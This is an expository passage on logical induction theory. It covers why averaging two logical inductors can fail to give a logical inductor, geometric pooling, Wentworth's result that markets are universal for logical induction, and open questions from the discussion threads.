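On a late enough day, the prices of Sₙ are close to these:

| | First inductor | Second inductor | Linear pool, equal weights | Geometric pool, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sₙ is true | 50¢ | $1 | 75¢ | $1 |
| Sₙ is false | 50¢ | 0¢ | 25¢ | 0¢ |

Garrabrant's trader buys a share of Sₙ when the average price is near 75 cents and sells one when it is near 25. It then waits for the deductive process to settle the sentence before trading again. From some day on, every share it buys pays a dollar and every share it sells pays nothing, so it makes about 25 cents a share. It may lose on finitely many earlier trades, but it never has more than one share outstanding. The average of the two inductors is therefore not a logical inductor, because the trader's gains are unlimited while its losses are bounded.

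This trader is fast because it never computes f(n) or runs either inductor. It only checks whether the average price is above or below 50 cents. Buying a share at 75 cents amounts to buying half a share from the first inductor at 50 cents a share and half from the second at $1 a share. All the profit comes from the half bought from the first inductor, but the trader couldn't have worked out whether to buy or sell from that inductor's price alone.

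The trader can also exploit an average with unequal weights. If the first inductor has a weight of 10%, the average price is near 95 cents or 5 cents, and the trader makes about 5 cents a share. The average is a logical inductor only if one of the two has all the weight.

The average also fails the calibration theorem, because from some day on, every Sₙ it prices between 70 and 80 cents is true. This is an extreme case of Ranjan and Gneiting's result that a linear pool of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated.

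### The geometric pool of the same pair

Garrabrant's post doesn't discuss geometric pooling, and the arguments under this heading are our own working, not published results.

The first inductor's odds for Sₙ are close to even, so the equally weighted pool's odds are close to the square root of the second inductor's. If the second inductor's price is 99 cents, the pool's price is 91 cents, and if it is 99.99 cents, the pool's price is 99 cents. When the second inductor's error is a small e, the pool's error is about √e, which goes to zero as e does. The 25-cent profit therefore disappears, so this counterexample doesn't apply to the geometric pool.

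The pool may still be exploitable, because small profits can add up. Suppose the second inductor's errors on the traded sentences are 1%, a quarter of 1%, a ninth of 1% and so on. A trader that bought or sold one share of each sentence in the second market would make less than 2 cents in total, however long it continued. The pool's errors on the same sentences are about 9%, 5%, 3% and so on, shrinking roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3. The sum of these errors is infinite, so the same trades against the pool would earn unlimited profits, although the first dollar would take more than ten thousand trades. Whether a trader can exploit the geometric pool of Garrabrant's pair in this way depends on how fast the second inductor's errors shrink.

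Two inductors can disagree forever about claims that the axioms never settle, because the criterion doesn't fix the limiting prices of those claims. Suppose exactly one of three undecidable claims is true, and the first inductor's limiting prices are 50, 25 and 25 cents while the second's are 25, 50 and 25. Pooling these prices geometrically, one claim at a time, gives prices that add up to 98.2 cents, as they did for two experts with the same probabilities. Once the deductive process has established that exactly one of the claims is true, and the prices have nearly settled, a trader can buy one share of each every day and make about 1.8 cents each time without risk.

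This argument assumes that two inductors over the same deductive process can disagree in this way. They can, at least if the process treats all the symbols for unknown bits, b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, alike. An inductor's limiting price for the claim that the bits alternate 010101… stays above some fixed amount, however many bits the claim covers. But there are many strings of the same length with equally many 0s and 1s, and when the length is great enough, at least one of them must cost less than that amount. Swapping the names of some of the symbols turns the alternating string into this cheaper one. Making the same swaps throughout the inductor's price lists gives a second inductor, in which each string has the other's price. The third claim, that the bits match neither string, costs the same in both. The pooled prices of the three claims then add up to less than a dollar.

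The linear pool handles these claims correctly. Rescaling the three geometric prices together would correct them, but the geometric pool is not given the information that they belong together.

### Every logical inductor as a market

The proof that LIA works shows that a market containing all efficient traders produces a logical inductor. John Wentworth proves a converse in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019). Any logical inductor's prices, however a program computes them, are the prices of some market that contains all the efficient traders and one extra trader who balances their orders.

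Wentworth starts with a single efficient trader and the prices we want to reproduce. We know what the trader orders at those prices, so we add a balancing trader that places the opposite orders. Purchases then equal sales, so the market clears at the desired prices.

So far, this would work for any prices, even in a market that keeps "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. Giving the balancing trader a finite budget rules out such markets. If the other trader buys a share of "1+1=2" every day, the balancing trader loses 50 cents a day, so a $100 budget runs out after 200 days, and any finite budget runs out eventually. But if the prices can't be exploited, the other trader's possible gains have a limit, and so do the balancing trader's losses, since it loses whatever the other trader gains. With a budget above that limit, the balancing trader can take the other side of every trade indefinitely.

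When all the efficient traders are in the market, the balancing trader takes the opposite of their combined order. For this step, Wentworth requires the traders' budgets to have a finite total. That limits their losses, but the limits on infinitely many traders' gains could still add up to infinity. Giving each trader a small enough weight makes the total of the weighted gains finite, although such weights may not be computable.

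The proof must also ensure that the market clears only at the desired prices. If the balancing trader just cancels everyone else's orders, the market clears at every price. The trader can fix this by also ordering shares in proportion to the gap between the desired price and the actual one. This extra order is zero only at the desired price.

The balancing trader therefore has to know the inductor's prices in advance, and it may need to run the inductor's whole program to place its orders. So we learn little from the theorem about where an inductor's prices come from. Wentworth notes that there may be other ways to compute them than simulating a market. A commenter on the post points out that LIA has no balancing trader, because its market maker takes the other side of the trades.

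No market of this kind produces the average of Garrabrant's two inductors. The balancing trader would have to sell shares for 75 cents that pay a dollar and buy shares for 25 cents that pay nothing. It would lose 25 cents on each share, so a budget of $100 would run out after about 400 shares.

### Averaging prices or merging traders

We could also combine the two inductors by putting both sets of traders into one market. The second inductor's traders already include all of the first's, so the merged market is another market for the second, stronger set, and its price for Sₙ tends to the truth.

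A simplified version shows how the two methods differ. Suppose one trader trusts the first inductor and orders 0.5 − m shares of Sₙ at a price of m. The other trusts the second inductor and orders 1 − m shares if Sₙ is true and −m shares if it is false. They trade in LIA with equal weights and exact fixed points, and each sentence settles before the next comes up.

| Sentences settled so far | Average of the two price lists, if the next is true | Single market's price, if the next is true |
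|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75¢ | 75¢ |
| 16 | 75¢ | 83¢ |
| 34 | 75¢ | 90¢ |
| 59 | 75¢ | 94¢ |

The single market and the average start at the same price. In the single market, the first trader sells a quarter of a share at 75 cents whenever the sentence is true, and buys a quarter of a share at 25 cents whenever it is false. It loses 6.25 cents either way, so after 16 sentences it has lost a dollar and Budgeter stops the trader's smallest copy. The next copy stops after another 18 sentences, and the one after that after another 25. In the average, the first inductor's prices keep half the weight forever, because the inductor loses no money by pricing sentences at 50 cents.

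### Open questions

Garrabrant's counterexample concerns the prices on day n. Each Sₙ is eventually settled, so both inductors' prices for it converge to the same value. In a comment under the post, Sam Eisenstat asked whether the set of limiting prices is convex. A reply, which credits a conversation with Garrabrant and Michael Dennis, explains that it can't be, because logical inductors are computer programs and so there are only countably many of them, while two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages. Whether the set is closed under averaging with rational or computable weights remains open.

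Another commenter on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* noted that the two inductors have very different strengths, and asked what happens if they can see each other. This could mean that traders in each market are allowed to use the other market's prices, or only that no trader with this information exploits either market. No one in the thread says whether the inductors' averages would then be logical inductors.

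Garrabrant's pair doesn't meet the condition, because a trader in the first market who could see the second inductor's prices would buy Sₙ at 50 cents whenever its price there was near $1, and make 50 cents a share.

A trader's gain against the average price is the average of what the same orders would have gained in each market. This doesn't prove that the average of two logical inductors is itself a logical inductor, because a trader could exploit the average without exploiting either market. In some plausible worlds, it could win without limit in the first market and lose without limit in the second, and in others it could do the reverse. Its gain against the average would never fall far below zero, but it would exploit neither market because its losses in each would be unlimited.

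The proof does work if no efficient trader can exploit the two markets by trading in both at once, because a trader that exploited the average could do so by placing half of each order in each market. But this condition is much stronger than requiring each market to be a logical inductor on its own. Traders who can use both markets will buy a sentence where its price is lower and sell it where its price is higher, so the two inductors' prices for it must converge to the same value, and averaging them then changes little.
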